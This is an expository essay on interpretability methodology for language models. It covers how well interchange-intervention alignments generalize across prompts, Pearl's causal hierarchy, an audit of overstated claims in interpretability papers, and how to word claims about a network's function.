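Which background changes matter depends on the subject. Woodward points out that economists care whether their generalizations would fail when people get new information, but not whether they would fail after brain surgery. He argues that once we specify a set of changes, whether the relation holds under them is a factual question rather than a subjective one. For a language model, the set might include paraphrases, longer prompts and other languages.

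We can also make a sensitive claim insensitive by adding the missing condition. For example, "This genotype produces the trait between 15°C and 18°C" is true whatever the temperature is. We can do the same for a claim about a network by restricting the algorithm to a consistent subset of inputs, provided we can identify the condition that defines the subset.

### An alignment that works in one template

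Suppose an alignment fitted on statements scores 98% on statements but 50% on questions, the same score as at a site with no effect. If the network answers the questions correctly, it must get the subject's grammatical number from somewhere. A researcher can narrow the possibilities by testing the original alignment unchanged and then fitting a new one on questions.

| Result on questions | Most likely explanation |
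|---|---|
| The original alignment works | Both templates use the same location and a compatible code |
| It fails, but a new alignment at the same site works | The site is the same but the code differs |
| Only an alignment at another site works | The network stores the variable elsewhere |
| No new alignment works | The algorithm differs, or the search was too limited |

The original alignment must also work on its own template. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a variant of DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model. On 64 new pairs, the IIA was 1.6% (one success) for one version and 12.5% (eight successes) for the other. The IIA was already 3.1% and 9.4% on the pairs used to choose between training runs, so the alignments had never worked and the results on new pairs don't show a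 failure to transfer.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, report a more successful transfer. They gave three models from different families short passages in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, a dream, the past or a hypothetical situation. Each passage ends with an instruction to consider the object. Using DAS, they found a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which of the two colours the model gives. A subspace fitted on one type of context also controlled the colour given in the others, much more reliably than a random subspace did. The models scored between 0.71 and 0.89 on the paper's transfer index.

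This is evidence that the mechanism is insensitive to the type of context. But the passages share most other features, including the short sentences, the colours and the final instruction, so the result covers few background changes. The index is also not an IIA.

Other results from 2026 concern wording and format, but use different measures:

- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the important connections in models that rate text, then reworded the instructions and traced them again. In one case, 74.9% of the connections overlapped, compared with 65–70% for two halves of the same data and under 5% by chance.
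- *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found that steering vectors mostly still worked when the prompts were paraphrased, though noticeably less well.
- *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) copied activations between prompts that demonstrate a task with examples. Copying them at the examples' outputs transferred the task 94% of the time, and copying them at the inputs never did.

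The first two results suggest that rewording is a fairly mild change. The last gives reason to expect more trouble from a new answer format, because the states that transfer the task come from the outputs. But overlapping connections can carry different codes, and steering adds a vector instead of swapping a state. Finding out whether an alignment keeps its IIA in a new format requires running the original alignment in that format.

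### Predicting which unfamiliar prompts a model gets right

If a known mechanism produces a model's correct answers, checking whether the model uses it on unfamiliar prompts might reveal which answers are wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They varied the prompts in ten ways without changing the correct procedure, such as by adding typos, translating the template or using another currency.

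Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows when the task is to name a city's country:

1. Use DAS to find a subspace that carries the country, with familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Give the model an unfamiliar prompt about a new city and record its answer, say "Peru".
3. Copy the subspace's state from this run into several familiar prompts about other cities.
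4. Count how often the model now answers "Peru". The more often it does, the more likely the original answer is to be correct.

Huang and colleagues evaluated the predictions on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. On the name-completion task with Chinese names, it scored 0.997, while the best method based on the model's confidence scored 0.767. On a task with longer passages, a confidence-based method scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860.

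In one experiment, the prompt gives two example cities from the same country before asking about a city elsewhere. Some choices of country reduce the model's accuracy more than others:

| Country of the two examples | Model's accuracy | AUC-ROC, confidence | AUC-ROC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.866 | 0.947 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.693 | 0.931 |

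These predictions, though impressive, do not establish that the mechanism persists on unfamiliar prompts, because AUC-ROC depends only on how the prompts are ranked. Suppose swaps from every correctly answered prompt succeed 30% of the time, and swaps from every wrongly answered prompt 20% of the time. The AUC-ROC is then a perfect 1, although most swaps fail. If all swaps from all prompts succeeded, it would be 0.5. The plot comparing IIA with AUC-ROC covers only familiar settings, where the two rise together until IIA approaches 100% and the correlation disappears.

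The swaps also always use the unfamiliar prompt as the source. They test whether the model encodes the variable in the usual way on an unfamiliar prompt, but not whether it then uses that encoding. Testing this would require using unfamiliar prompts as bases too.

The study supports the weaker conclusion that, for the Chinese names, the original subspace still carries something that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model stored the variable elsewhere on all unfamiliar prompts, swaps from right and wrong answers should fail alike, and the AUC-ROC would be close to 0.5. The score of 0.997 for the Chinese names makes this very unlikely.

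### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalize because researchers use evidence about one question to support a claim about another. They sort questions using a hierarchy from Judea Pearl, which the table applies to the choice between "is" and "are".

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A correlate with B? | A probe can predict number from the state at layer 8. |
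| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Across prompts, replacing the state at layer 8 changes the verb. |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | On "The manager", a plural state would have produced "are". |

Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state their estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the interventions they allow, and the alternative explanations they cannot rule out. The last item on their checklist is to state the inputs and models to which the claim applies "and not beyond".

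The paper is less clear about whether interchange interventions count as interventional or counterfactual. Its codebook classifies swaps of aligned subspaces as interventional, while its checklist counts interchange interventions as counterfactual. An appendix explains that the test measures a regularity across pairs of inputs, whereas a true counterfactual requires specifying what stays fixed for an individual case.

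An experimenter can run a network twice on the same prompt and replace one internal state the second time, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. If the network has no randomness, the second run shows what it would have output on that prompt with that state replaced. A single swap can therefore answer a counterfactual question, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over such answers. The experimenter still has to choose whether to hold backup components fixed during the swap.

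The claim that "the network computes V" covers a whole class of inputs, but the top level of Pearl's hierarchy concerns one case. Moving up the hierarchy therefore does not justify inferring a general claim from an interchange intervention accuracy score. It is more useful to require that the claim state which inputs it covers.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues also examined how often interpretability papers use stronger language than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned one of Pearl's levels to each claim's method and one to its wording, with some human oversight. "Correlates with" counts as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "computes" as counterfactual. The model flagged a claim if its wording was at a higher level than its method.

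By this measure, 53.5% of the claims were potentially too strong, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so limited space does not explain it.

Seven models then repeated the classification with a fixed prompt and flagged between 34.4% and 65.6% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, now flagged only 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims.

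Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, since they learned from much of the same literature. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for details such as where the claim appeared in the paper. The annotators classified claims with hedges such as "may encode" as if they had no hedge. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the overall rate fell to 47.0%.

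The codebook treats the verb "encodes" as counterfactual, but the checklist in the same paper treats it as associational. A probe-based claim that a model encodes something is therefore two levels too strong by the codebook but acceptable by the checklist. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

The audit is a poor guide to claims based on IIA in particular, because its levels do not measure how far a claim extends beyond the tested inputs. "The network computes V" would be flagged even if the researcher had tested every possible input, because the codebook puts "computes" at a higher level than the method. But a researcher who tested one template could write "this site mediates verb agreement in English" without being flagged, since both the wording and the method are interventional.

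### From an effect to a function

A claim about function goes beyond the claim that a site carries V and affects the output. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give three conditions from mainstream theories for an activation pattern to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the feature.

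Swaps between correctly answered inputs are evidence for the first two conditions, but testing for misrepresentation requires inputs that the network gets wrong. Suppose the network writes "are" after a singular subject, and we copy the state at the number site into its run on another prompt. If the verb in that run becomes plural, the site held the wrong value, and if it becomes singular, the site held the right value and the mistake happened later.

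The test on science questions in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* is of this kind. When the model had answered the source wrongly, swapping one subspace usually made it repeat the wrong answer on the base. We could equally say that the subspace misrepresents the correct option or that it accurately represents the option the model chose. We cannot decide between these descriptions from the swaps, because they do not show what the subspace is supposed to carry.

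Philosophers disagree about what determines a part's function. On one view, the function of a part is the effect for which it was selected, so the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a sound. For a network, a claim about function would then be a claim about training, and evidence for it would have to come from how the part developed. On another view, the function of a part is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system. Interchange interventions are much more direct evidence for this kind of claim, but we have to name the ability first. The results may differ depending on whether we choose "answering correctly" or "committing to an answer".

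If one layer computes V and the next ten pass it on unchanged, a swap at any of those layers can score 100%. So to show that a component computes V, we need further evidence that V is missing from its input and present in its output. The score also doesn't depend on how the algorithm reaches V, so two procedures that always assign the same value to V will get the same score.

### Whether an approximate abstraction explains

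Few networks match an algorithm perfectly, so it matters whether an imperfect match can explain anything. Millière and Buckner say that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network if IIA is 100%, and otherwise approximates it to the degree that IIA measures. They think an approximate abstraction can be faithful enough "for genuine explanation". *PLOT* makes a more limited claim, that a high IIA supports the correspondence between algorithm and network for the evaluated pairs but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

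*PLOT* is right about exactness for IIA as researchers usually measure it, since the network with fallback copies scored 100% on single swaps but failed on joint ones. The formal definition of abstraction requires specifying both how to intervene and which activations stand for which values. *PLOT* also observes that an alignment method such as DAS specifies only how to intervene.

The case for approximate explanations is stronger, because demanding a perfect match would mean rejecting most scientific models, including the simplified model of El Niño. But Millière and Buckner do not say how high the score must be, and they also require a good explanation to identify reusable parts whose manipulation has systematic effects "across many inputs and conditions".

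By that standard, an alignment that scores 85% on each of twenty varied templates, where inert sites score 50%, explains more than one that scores 99% on a single template. A narrow range of conditions limits an explanation more than a few failures do. A claim limited to one population can still explain what happens within it, just as the genotype helps explain the trait of an organism that developed at 16°C, but the explanation is incomplete without the temperature. Approximate abstractions can therefore be explanatory, but the score alone supports only a claim about the tested population.

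### Rewriting a claim

One claim about function is that the model works out the position of the correct option and uses it to choose its answer. The evidence could be the DAS results on the multiple-choice test from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, which has questions such as "Coconuts are brown. What color are coconuts?" Interventions on a site that doesn't affect the output would fail on every input pair where the correct option's position differs and pass on every pair where only the labels differ.

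A version that fits this evidence is longer:

On four-option questions about the colours of objects, DAS found a linear subspace that affects which position the model picks. After a swap in this subspace, the model gave the predicted label in all 50 test pairs where only the position differed, and in about 86% of the 37 pairs where the labels differed too. When only the labels differed, the answer should have stayed the same, but about one swap in ten changed it.

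The new version uses "affects" because the subspace might only pass on a position computed in earlier layers. It refers to the position the model picks because this matches the correct position whenever the model answers correctly. It includes the number of pairs because the samples are small. Even 50 successes out of 50 independent pairs are compatible with a true rate of about 93%, and for 37 pairs Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±22 points.

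Further tests could justify some of the original wording. To support the claim that the result holds for multiple-choice questions in general, the researcher could test the same subspace on law and mathematics questions, and with options labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo", a change Huang and colleagues made. Testing questions the model answers wrongly would show whether the subspace follows the model's choice or the correct option. To say that the model "works out" the position at this point, the researcher would have to show that no earlier layer represents it.
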